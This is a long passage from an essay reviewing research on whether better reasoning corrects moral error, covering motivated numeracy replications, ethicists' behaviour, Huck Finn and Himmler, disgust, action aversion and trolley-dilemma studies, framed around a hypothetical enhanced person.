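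Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Two more versions replaced the cities with patients and the ban with a cream for skin rashes. Each participant saw one of the four versions. The researchers had also measured everyone's politics and numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a readiness to use them carefully.

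Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, numeracy helped, as expected. Only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy chose the right answer, but 75% of those in roughly the top tenth did. In the handgun versions, only 57% of the top tenth were right.

Numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it favoured their side than when it favoured the other. The gap was 25 points for less numerate partisans. Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin cream tables.

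The researchers think this happens because people work hard only when they dislike the easy answer. A Republican who glances at a table that seems to support gun control has a reason to look again, and a numerate one will find the mistake. When people like the quick answer, even the numerate ones accept it without checking. Fred could reason this way about Steve, carefully examining any evidence of his innocence but accepting evidence of his guilt after a glance.

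The experiment's own data and design give reasons for caution. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could have been quite small. The estimate also depended heavily on the few participants who scored high enough to count as highly numerate. The numeracy test included three puzzles designed to catch people who accept the first answer that occurs to them. Someone with a high score might therefore have been clever, reflective or both, and the experiment couldn't show which trait produced the wider gap.

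### Later tests of motivated numeracy

Other researchers have mostly struggled to reproduce this result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication by an independent team, with an Australian sample, along with six papers that reported failures and three that reported mixed results. The same two researchers co-wrote four of the nine papers reporting failures or mixed results, so those results are not fully independent.

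Ballarini and Sloman reported one of the early failures to replicate the finding in 2017. Their participants favoured answers that suited their beliefs, but the more numerate ones didn't do so more than the others. When people had to consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering, the highly numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. They seem to have been poor at thinking of the unwelcome interpretation but good at recognizing it once they were shown it. A guest post on Kahan's site, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether this study was a convincing replication of the original.

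Persson and colleagues did not reproduce the original finding in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan of analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to keep trying different analyses until one works. Stagnaro and colleagues count this replication as one of the mixed results rather than an outright failure.

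Kahan and Peters had responded to earlier failed replications by arguing that the samples were too small and too unlike the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a panel representative of the US population, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was suitable. They preregistered the study and recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the first experiment. Each person saw a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The tables used the same numbers as before.

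People showed a clear bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, but numeracy helped almost exactly as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a bias of about 19 points and the more numerate half about 2 points. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the halves could have been chance. Taxation was the only issue with a pattern similar to the original one, and that too could have been chance.

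Here, ability neither removed nor amplified the flaw. The more numerate participants made fewer mistakes of every kind but leaned towards their own side just as much as the less numerate ones. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports something similar: numerate people's judgements were less biased in absolute terms, but numeracy didn't change how closely the direction of the bias followed their attitudes.

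Stagnaro and colleagues also asked whether people's earlier beliefs, rather than their politics, explained the lean towards their own side. Someone who already believes that gun control reduces crime has some reason to doubt a single table that suggests otherwise, even if they don't care what their friends think. When the researchers took earlier beliefs into account, the effect of politics fell only slightly, to about 8 points.

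*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) examined the reasons people gave for their answers. In three studies with 2,799 participants, people again read gun control data more accurately when they liked the result. Numeracy and mental effort each made people more accurate, but neither was related to the bias. People who reached a correct answer they liked had often relied on a convenient argument that happened to support it. Kahan's explanation requires that liking the answer lead them to the valid statistical argument instead.

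This finding weakens the idea that clever people defend their errors better because they can make better excuses. If a bad excuse satisfies the person who makes it, the ability to make a good one adds nothing to their confidence. That ability could still matter when they have to convince someone else. Fred may need only a flimsy story to satisfy himself, but a much better one to recruit an accomplice or persuade a jury.

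Other recent work suggests that the effect of cognitive ability varies with the topic. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on politicized topics such as climate change and public health. People with more cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, including when the truth contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, ability increased motivated judgement, which seemed greater on more complex topics. *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), adds a small piece of evidence consistent with this. Participants' first conclusions followed their ideology, but the bias fell significantly when the researchers simplified the problem.

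According to *In the Eye of the Beholder (2026)*, more educated liberals and conservatives in the United States disagree more about how effective guns are for defence. This resembles the original motivated numeracy result, but education isn't the same as skill in reasoning. Educated partisans may have heard more of their own side's arguments, which could make them more partisan even if they never misread a table.

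Together, the later tests make it unlikely that numerical ability generally increases political bias, but they give little support to the hope that numerical ability removes it. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* similarly found, across a wider range of experiments, that intelligence was only very weakly related to the size of myside bias, which is the tendency to search for or judge evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks.

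### Seeing one's own bias

Fred might still correct himself if he could see that he was biased. But most people think they are less prone to bias than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich asked people how prone they thought they and others were to various biases, and found that those who scored higher on several measures of cognitive sophistication had larger blind spots.

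A magazine article presented this as proof that smart people are more biased, but the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the paper makes no such claim. West and colleagues wrote that most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises. The blind spot, which is the belief that other people are more biased than oneself, is unusual because it grew with cognitive sophistication.

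The study's tests of bias gave little support to that belief, since the sophisticated participants generally did no better on them than anyone else. People who thought themselves unusually free of a bias didn't generally show less of it either. These correlations don't show that making someone cleverer would enlarge their blind spot, but they do suggest that self-examination is a poor way to find flaws. That is a difficulty for any proposal in which a faster or cleverer version of a person decides what to change about themselves.

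A willingness to reflect may help more than intelligence does. Psychologists use the term "actively open-minded thinking" for a readiness to look for evidence against one's own opinions and take it seriously. The PsyPost article *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes a study that presented participants with exaggerated political claims, such as that prestigious universities conspire to keep minority students out. Liberal participants tended to agree with these claims, while participants who scored high on open-mindedness tended to reject them. The researchers thought that open-minded people are better at separating whether a claim is true from whether they want it to be.

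If so, it matters a great deal which trait an enhancement increases. Running Fred's mind a thousand times faster would give him more time to look for evidence that he is wrong, but it wouldn't make him want to look for it.

### Philosophers' judgements

Professional philosophers should be a favourable case for the view that better thinking corrects moral errors, because they are used to abstract argument, know the standard problems, and reflect on them for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether this experience protects philosophers from irrelevant influences, and compared them with academics in other subjects.

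One test used the trolley problem, a family of cases about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others from a runaway trolley. A reader's judgment about whether killing the one person is wrong shouldn't depend on which case they see first. If it does, there is an order effect. The other test used a version of a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the usual version, one programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the first programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the second when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

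Philosophers showed substantial effects of both kinds and were no less susceptible than the other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it, didn't reduce the effects. According to a guest post at Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, earlier work by the same pair found order effects in moral philosophers even after accounting for familiarity with the cases and self-reported expertise, and later studies have confirmed such findings.

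Pausing did not help the philosophers, which seems at odds with Ballarini and Sloman's experiment, where considering other interpretations did help numerate people. One difference is that Ballarini and Sloman's participants were shown the competing interpretations, whereas the philosophers had to come up with their own. Another is that a numerate person can recognize the right answer in a table of numbers, while a philosopher who thinks of a new description of a trolley case has no similar way to check which description to trust.

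This is a particular problem for extrapolation. If an expert's verdict depends on which case came first, an AI that models a person's moral education could get different verdicts by changing the order of the reading list. The person's volition would then have more of what Yudkowsky calls "spread" than their confidence suggests. But the experiments tested brief judgements about artificial cases, and a philosopher with years to compare all the cases might settle on the same answer whatever the order.

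### Ethics professors and an ethics class

People's conduct can differ from their moral judgements. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The survey covered eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also check what people did.

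The ethicists held somewhat stricter moral views. But Schwitzgebel (2011), announcing a draft of the study in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reported that they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. They also weren't consistently better at living by their own standards. Compared with the other groups, their behaviour matched their stated views most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

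The emails provided the most direct check because the researchers sent some and counted the replies. BioEdge reports that ethicists answered 62% of them and professors outside philosophy answered 58%, not a significant difference. The vast majority of ethicists had said ignoring students' emails was wrong. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of such emails answered about 64% of the researchers' emails.

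Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) summarized several of their studies in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, saying that ethicists behave no better on average than other professors. They took this as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over what people believe and do. The evidence has weaknesses, some of which *The Behavior of Ethicists* acknowledges. People exaggerate their virtues in surveys, behaviour at a conference may not be typical, and people disagree over what counts as behaving well. People who find morality difficult may also be drawn to studying it. If so, they might have behaved worse than average without studying ethics, and it might have helped them.

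A better test is to teach ethics to some people and not to others. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found only four usable studies of how this affects behaviour, two on honesty and two on donations to charity. They suggested no overall effect, but Schwitzgebel thought they were too limited to support much of a conclusion.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, ran a controlled study with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Half studied the ethics of eating meat, and the other half studied charitable giving. Each group read an article on its topic, could watch an optional video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. The researchers then examined anonymized records of the students' meal card purchases without their knowledge.

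*Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* (Daily Nous, 2019) reported early figures on students who had studied the ethics of meat. The share of their spending that went on meat fell from 52% to 45%, with no sign of rising again during the two months for which the researchers had data. The same researchers ran a follow-up study with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). All of the students read and discussed a philosophical argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched footage of factory farms. Students again ate less meat afterwards.

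These results are the best evidence here that moral argument can change what people do. The researchers changed what students had studied, instead of comparing people who had chosen different careers, and they measured purchases instead of asking about them. A fall of seven percentage points is also large for a single class. But meal cards record only what students buy on campus, and students who gave up burgers at lunch might have eaten them elsewhere. Footage and an hour with classmates may also have influenced the students, apart from the arguments. Sidgwick would have expected footage to do more than facts, because it makes an outcome easier to feel.

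The choice of topic probably helped too. Scientific American reports that the researchers chose meat partly because students' opinions about it are variable and unstable. People without a firm view have little to defend, but Fred has hated Steve for some time and has already justified it to himself. A class on the ethics of killing might affect him much less than the class on meat affected the students, particularly since he already agrees that hatred is no reason to kill.

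### From differences between people to an enhanced person

Most of these studies compare different people at one time, while an enhancement changes one person. Highly numerate people may also have had different schools, jobs and friends, any of which could explain how they reason. Making Fred numerate wouldn't give him that background, so he might not come to reason as they do.

Experiments that train people are a better guide. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) found in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* that arithmetic training improved people's numeracy and made their judgements about risk more consistent. But McKenna and Dunning found that statistical training didn't reduce people's tendency to favour conclusions they like. Both studies used modest amounts of training, so they can't show what would happen if someone came to reason far better than a statistician.

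The tests also cover only ordinary levels of ability. Kahan and colleagues counted seven correct answers out of nine as high numeracy. A trend among ordinary scores may continue beyond them, level off or reverse. On questions with a clear answer, it has to change eventually, because enough ability would eliminate the error whatever the person wanted to believe. Suppose people at a certain level correctly read 60% of the tables that support their views and 51% of those that don't. Both figures can rise together for a while, but someone who reads every table correctly has no gap between them.

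An enhanced person would spend their time not on such easy questions but on problems that were hard even for them, where wishful thinking could still bias their conclusions. The findings by Cefala and by Lindholm and their colleagues, that bias grows with complexity and shrinks when a problem becomes simpler, point in this direction. Other people would then find the bias unusually hard to notice, because they could not follow the argument. The problem may be worse for moral questions, since people often disagree about what would count as a correct answer.

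Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also had only a short delay to reconsider, while a fast emulation might have centuries. A century of work would presumably correct some errors that a short delay does not. But the emulation could also spend that century building an elaborate system to justify a grudge, and we can't tell from a questionnaire which is more likely.

Finally, the reason intelligence improves cooperation might disappear. In the repeated game described earlier, a clever player cooperates because the other player can retaliate. If the other player can't retaliate, or never realizes that anyone has cheated, cheating earns 5 in every round. At *p* = 0.75 that is worth 20, compared with 12 for cooperating, and cheating is the better choice at every value of *p*. An enhanced person surrounded by ordinary people might often be able to cheat without facing retaliation. The experiments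 by Proto and colleagues don't show how such a person would behave, because none of the players had that advantage.

Comparisons between people are still useful for ruling out general laws. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, the gap neither widened nor narrowed with numeracy, so better reasoning neither always feeds partisan bias nor always cures it. But such comparisons mostly measure how well people reason or how they behave, and they seldom show what stops a particular person from acting on a bad argument. Fred, for example, already has a bad argument for killing Steve, and if he is squeamish about blood, his squeamishness may have done more to stop him than his reasoning has.

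## When does hesitation stop people from doing wrong?

Fred's squeamishness about blood might stop him from killing Steve, although it has little to do with Steve. Fred would feel just as queasy about a nosebleed, and he might feel nothing if he could poison Steve from another town. Pity and guilt seem to have more to do with right and wrong, but they can also stop a person from doing the right thing. Whether hesitation stops someone from doing wrong depends on what provokes it and whether it is strong enough to change what the person does.

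### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy, Huck, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses an episode from their journey to examine what happens when sympathy conflicts with a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproved of. He used "sympathy" to mean any kind of fellow feeling, including a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone else.

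As Jim gets close to freedom, Huck starts to feel guilty. He grew up among people who saw owning a slave as no different from owning anything else, and he has never questioned this. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done Huck no harm. When Jim says that he will steal his own children if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified and decides to turn him in. He immediately feels "light as a feather".

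Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly. Two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and answers that the man is white. He decides afterwards that he is too weak to do right and may as well stop trying.

Bennett noticed that Huck's reasons all favour betraying Jim. Huck thinks that Miss Watson doesn't deserve to lose Jim, and that Jim's children belong to a man Huck has never met. Huck has only a feeling in favour of protecting Jim. It never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong, or that Jim can't be stolen because nobody can own a person.

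Guilt makes Huck hesitate to help Jim, but he also hesitates to betray Jim because he is fond of him. He trusts the guilt because he can defend it, and despises his affection because he can't. His relief when he decides to turn Jim in is no better a guide, since it shows only that he has stopped fighting his guilt.

Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and commanded the Nazi concentration camps, also felt a conflict between sympathy and principle, but he acted on his bad principles. In a speech to SS generals, he said that most of them knew what it meant to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand, and he praised them for enduring it while remaining "decent fellows". He didn't want his men to become heartless or break down. As Bennett reads him, Himmler held on to his own sympathy because he thought it nobler to feel it and carry out the killings anyway. He suffered from nausea and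 stomach convulsions, and Bennett agreed with Himmler's doctor that this conflict caused them.

Himmler took pride in his revulsion, which he had come to see as a burden that only the strong could bear. Stronger revulsion would have made him prouder without giving him more reason to stop.

The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have avoided the conflict. He taught that sinners deserve to suffer in hell forever, and that the saints in heaven will watch without pity because they will know pity isn't fitting. Bennett suspected that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life. Someone like that gets no warning from their feelings when their principles are bad.

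Bennett thought that people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother may do wrong, for example, if she gives in to her sick child's fear of the doctor. Principles also guide people when they are too angry or depressed to care about anyone. But he thought that people should test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did. Owen went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist because of what he saw there. After watching a man choke on gas, he could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

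This advice is incomplete, because Bennett also thought that an Allied soldier in the Second World War would have been right to keep his sympathies in check when he saw terrible things. Himmler also kept his sympathies in check, and Bennett could distinguish the two only by saying that the Allies' cause was good. He admitted that he could not prove his own morality better than the ones he called bad. A person who isn't sure of their cause therefore needs a way to judge their hesitation that doesn't depend on the cause being good.

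### Acting for a good reason without knowing it

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argued that a feeling can respond to a real moral reason even if the person feeling it thinks it is a weakness. She holds that people deserve praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons. Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business doesn't meet this condition, since his motive is unrelated to what makes fair prices right. In Arpaly's view, people can meet it without knowing that their reasons are moral ones.

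Wanting to do right is not enough to keep someone from doing wrong. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron, who believes that killing is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do the right thing. Her ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong, though, and his scruple wouldn't stop him from killing a neighbour of hers who wasn't Jewish. Ron wants to do whatever is right, but he lacks a concern for the things that make acts right, such as people's well-being and autonomy. Arpaly draws this distinction in a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*.

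Arpaly thinks Huck's reluctance to betray Jim can be read in two ways. Perhaps Huck just can't bear to see a man in chains, or is moved by some instinct like the one that makes people fond of animals with big eyes. Then he is a racist boy who happens to do something good, which is how Arpaly understands Bennett's view of him. On the other reading, Huck has learned something on the raft. Jim talks as Huck does and shares his superstitions and ignorance. Huck even finds himself apologizing to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men as less than human. Huck never reflects on any of this, but when he has the chance to betray Jim, he is reluctant largely because he has come to see Jim as a person.

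Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. In his diaries, Goebbels recorded frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. He called these attacks weakness of will, blamed them on tiredness, and overcame them easily. Suppose he was once too tired to resist and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he did it for the same reason as Huck, his concern would be shallow. Huck's concern is strong enough to override his beliefs about slavery even when he isn't exhausted.

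On this account, whether a person approves of their hesitation on reflection is a poor test of whether the hesitation is good. Huck's reluctance is better than Ron's, even though Ron approves of his own and Huck doesn't. Arpaly concedes that a person who can't tell their virtues from their vices is likely to try to change in ways that make them worse, and that some good acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for someone who deliberates badly.

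The account is also less useful to Huck than to someone judging him, since he would feel sick whichever reading is true. To tell which is true, we would need to know what his reluctance depends on. Arpaly's kinder reading is probably correct if his reluctance grew as he got to know Jim and would have been just as strong with Jim out of sight. It is probably wrong if he would have turned Jim in by letter without reluctance.

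### Kass and Nussbaum on repugnance

Huck's unexplained feeling led him to protect a man his society despised, but feelings just as strong and as hard to explain have also led people to despise one another.

Kass (1998) defended such feelings in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Scientists had recently cloned Dolly the sheep, and people were calling human cloning revolting, often without being able to say why. Kass agreed that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in the most important cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words, and that people who have lost the capacity for it are shallow. He doubted that any argument could fully capture the horror of incest, cannibalism or murder, and he didn't think this was a reason to distrust the horror.

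Kass treated widespread revulsion as initial evidence that something is wrong, and he put the burden of argument on people who dismiss it as timidity or superstition. He also argued that the first attempts to clone a person would carry a grave risk of deformity, that a cloned child would grow up being constantly compared with the original, and that parents would come closer to manufacturing children than having them.

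In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, Nussbaum (2004) objected that Kass's examples don't support his view. Rape, murder and a father's incest with his daughter all harm people who haven't consented, so we don't need revulsion to know that they are wrong. Only the mutilation of a corpse raises a puzzle, and Nussbaum thought that it called for more argument.

She also listed things that have disgusted many people: Jews, mixed-race couples, the novels of James Joyce, and disabled people who appear in public. If Kass says that the disgust was wise in all these cases, he is defending something monstrous. Otherwise, he needs a way to tell good disgust from bad, and he doesn't provide one. Many wrongs also fail to disgust people. Racism has been popular in many societies, and people often admire greed and sharp business practice.

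Nussbaum is slightly unfair to Kass when she says he wants a ban without further argument, because much of his article is argument. Her demand for a criterion is harder to answer. Kass's rule about the burden of argument would have helped opponents of interracial marriage as much as opponents of cloning, since both could point to widespread revulsion.

Nussbaum's explanation of why disgust misleads people draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. His participants sniffed the same smell of decay from two containers. They usually liked it if they thought it came from cheese and found it repellent if they thought it came from faeces. People will eat a detoxified mushroom but refuse a sterilized cockroach. Fear ends when the danger does, but disgust remains because it is about contamination. Nussbaum argues that people are uncomfortable about having animal bodies and project this discomfort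 onto other groups, whom they then treat as contaminating.

She doesn't reject all emotion. Indignation, for example, is a response to wrongful harm, and people can explain it to one another by pointing to the harm. She was also writing mainly about what the law should take into account. A feeling too unreliable to justify imprisoning a stranger might still be a good reason for someone to reconsider their own plans.

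Disgust has had defenders on the left as well. Dan Kahan, who later led the motivated numeracy experiment, called it essential to perceiving and condemning cruelty. The legal theorist William Miller made a similar claim, and Nussbaum replied that many harmless things disgust people and that whole societies have enjoyed inflicting cruelty on the powerless. Even if we need some disgust to respond properly to cruelty, it doesn't follow that whatever disgusts us is cruel.

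### What the body reacts to

Experiments can show what triggers people's hesitations, but not which hesitations are right. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues distinguished two possible reasons why people dislike harming others. One is outcome aversion, in which people care about the victim and dislike the act because of what it will do. The other is action aversion, in which the act itself has become unpleasant to them, whatever its result.

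To separate the two, they asked people to carry out pretend violence that everyone knew was harmless. Participants hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third did nonviolent things that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail or sawing at a cardboard loaf.

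The researchers measured how much each person's blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. They divided average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart was pumping and compared the result with a reading taken at rest. The average changes were as follows.

| Group | While thinking about the action | Just after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend violence | +34 | +10 |
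| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

People who were about to perform the violence reacted much more strongly than people who were about to watch it. This difference appeared before anyone had done or seen anything. Concern for the victim can't easily explain it, because the man with the pipe under his trousers was equally safe in both groups. Individual readings varied widely, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 108 participants from the physical results, mostly because of faulty or implausible measurements. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can be averse to an act itself.

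The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that people learn the aversion. Hitting someone tends to make them cry, their distress is unpleasant to see, and after enough repetitions hitting becomes unpleasant in itself. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* tested the related idea that actions pick up bad feelings from their past results. Participants who had experienced either bad or good results from breaking moral rules imagined acting in a play and shooting another actor with a prop gun. If the idea is right, those with bad experiences should find this harmless scene more unpleasant. The researchers concluded that the outcomes people experience affect how far they rely on moral rules rather than on weighing costs and benefits. So a hesitation may reflect real knowledge about what usually happens, and someone who keeps getting good results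 from breaking rules may come to hesitate less.

Cushman and colleagues warned that people may feel no action aversion when they cause harm through an ordinary movement. Signing an order for torture or pressing the button that drops a bomb looks and feels like signing or pressing anything else. The person knows what will follow, but the movement has never been accompanied by anyone's cries.

People may also misjudge how strongly they would hesitate until they have to act. *Virtual Morality* compared people who judged a moral dilemma with people who acted one out in virtual reality. Heart rate rose by an average of about 1.5 beats a minute among those judging and 5.6 among those acting.

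### When the aversion is missing

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is needed for normal emotions, especially social ones. In dilemmas where a distressing act would benefit a larger group, the patients were unusually likely to give the utilitarian answer, which is to choose the act that produces the greatest total well-being.

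According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such research, patients with this damage typically answer moral dilemmas much as other people do unless the choice involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. In those cases, they choose the utilitarian option more often and more quickly, and their skin shows less arousal. They also tend to judge acts by their results and neglect intentions, which distorts their view of failed attempts and accidents.

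Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage were more likely than healthy people to reject acts that would harm even one person, and showed more arousal.

Reluctance to harm others also seems fairly separate from executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, patients who were less averse to harming others had less concern for other people's feelings and were worse at taking their point of view. Harm aversion had no detectable relationship with executive function, though the study was small enough to miss a weak one. If the two are separate, someone could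 lose the reluctance and still plan as well as ever. Brain chemistry may matter too. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a deep-rooted aversion to harmful acts as a restraint on violence, and links it to serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells.

The patients' judgements changed when their emotions did, which shows that emotion helps to cause these judgements. This change doesn't show whether emotion had made the judgements more accurate. A utilitarian could say that Koenigs's patients had lost a bias.

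### What sacrificial dilemmas measure

Nearly all of this research relies on sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by killing one. In one version, you can pull a switch to send the trolley away from five people and towards one. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, but people are much less willing to push the man, and as many as 90% refuse.

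Some psychologists have treated the refusal as a mistake because it leads to four more deaths. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) studied what the other 10% are like. They gave 208 students 14 dilemmas of this kind and questionnaires about three traits: psychopathy, which is marked by low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking; Machiavellianism, which combines cynicism, emotional detachment and a readiness to manipulate people; and a sense that life has no meaning.

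Students who scored higher on each trait were more willing to sacrifice the one person, with correlations of 0.38 for psychopathy, 0.35 for Machiavellianism and 0.21 for meaninglessness. A correlation of 0.38 means that differences in psychopathy could account for only about 14% of the variation in students' answers. The links remained when the researchers controlled for students' sex and their wish to make a good impression.

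In 2008, Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel had asked philosophers to classify a widely used set of such dilemmas, and concluded that some didn't reliably pit utilitarian ideas against moral rules. Bartels and Pizarro repeated their analysis with only the seven dilemmas that had passed this check. The correlation with psychopathy fell to 0.30 and the one with Machiavellianism to 0.19, but all three traits still predicted people's answers.

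Bartels and Pizarro concluded that people can approve of sacrificing one person to save five for two different reasons. Some think hard about the dilemma and decide that five lives matter more than one, while others don't mind killing very much. Earlier studies had supported the first explanation by finding that people with more working memory and a more deliberative style were more likely to approve of the sacrifice. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* further supports the second, as does the brain imaging study *Cold or calculating*, which linked the more counterintuitive utilitarian judgements to a weaker emotional aversion to harming.

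*Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right* (Paytas, 2014) defended utilitarian verdicts against Bartels and Pizarro. If five deaths really are worse than one killing, a callous person's agreement doesn't make that false. Bartels and Pizarro's result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to recognize good moral judgement by its answers. Someone who would push the man may have overcome a strong aversion out of concern for the five, or may have felt none, and the second kind of person is far more dangerous when harming someone would save nobody.

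### Hesitating and doing it anyway

Himmler is an extreme example of someone who felt reluctant and went ahead, but ordinary people do the same. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, volunteers often hesitated but still obeyed when an experimenter told them to give another person what they believed were electric shocks.

*Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure* describes a virtual version of such an experiment. When people could choose freely, they took the harmful role only about 17% of the time and otherwise just watched. Another group, acting under orders, reported feeling more coerced and took longer to respond to harmful orders than to neutral ones. The delay suggests reluctance, but it does little to help a victim if the person still obeys. Aversion rarely stopped people in Cushman and colleagues' experiment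 either. Only one of the 108 participants refused to do any of the actions, although all of them knew that nobody would get hurt.

Hesitation is most likely to prevent a wrong when the act depends on one person's effort and nobody is pressing that person to act. Huck was alone in his canoe, and only he could tell the two men who was on the raft. If they had already known about Jim, Huck's sick feeling would not have protected Jim.

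When the right thing is to act quickly, hesitation itself causes harm. A man who sees a stranger collapse in the street may wait because he isn't sure anything is wrong, or because he doesn't want to look foolish, and the stranger may die while he waits. His reluctance feels much like the reluctance that stops people from doing wrong, since in both cases the person feels uneasy about acting and holds back.

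Feeling certain is no safer a guide than feeling doubtful. Bartels and Pizarro note, citing research by Linda Skitka and colleagues, that people with moral attitudes feel strongly that others ought to agree. Edwards presumably felt this way about hell, and Huck's neighbours did about slavery. Bennett described a modest doubt that even someone with firm convictions can have. It makes no sense to accept a moral principle while calling it bad, just as it makes no sense to say that you believe something false. But Bennett was sure that his morality as a whole could improve in ways he would later be glad of, so he tried to keep it open to pressure from his sympathies.

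### When a hesitation is evidence of wrongdoing

A hesitation is evidence that an act is wrong if the person is more likely to hesitate before wrong acts than before acceptable ones. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely:

odds that the act is wrong, given the hesitation = odds beforehand × (chance of hesitating if it is wrong ÷ chance of hesitating if it is acceptable)

Suppose a woman considers 100 acts, 10 of which are wrong, and she hesitates before 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the acceptable ones. She will hesitate before 8 wrong acts and 18 acceptable ones. When she hesitates, the chance that the act is wrong is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%, compared with 10% before she hesitated. That is a good reason to stop and think, though she will usually find that the act is acceptable. If she were so anxious that she hesitated before 80% of the acceptable acts too,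 she would learn nothing from hesitating, because the chance that the act is wrong would still be 10%.

Some people seem to hesitate more than others in general. In another of Cushman and colleagues' studies, people counted backwards in sevens, which is stressful but has nothing to do with morality. Those whose blood vessels tightened more during the counting later rated pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest as less acceptable. The correlation was modest (−0.31, among 51 people), and it disappeared when people answered only yes or no. Still, it suggests that part of a person's reluctance to harm reflects how easily they feel threatened. Hesitation is therefore better evidence that an act is wrong when it comes from someone who is normally calm than from someone who is always nervous.

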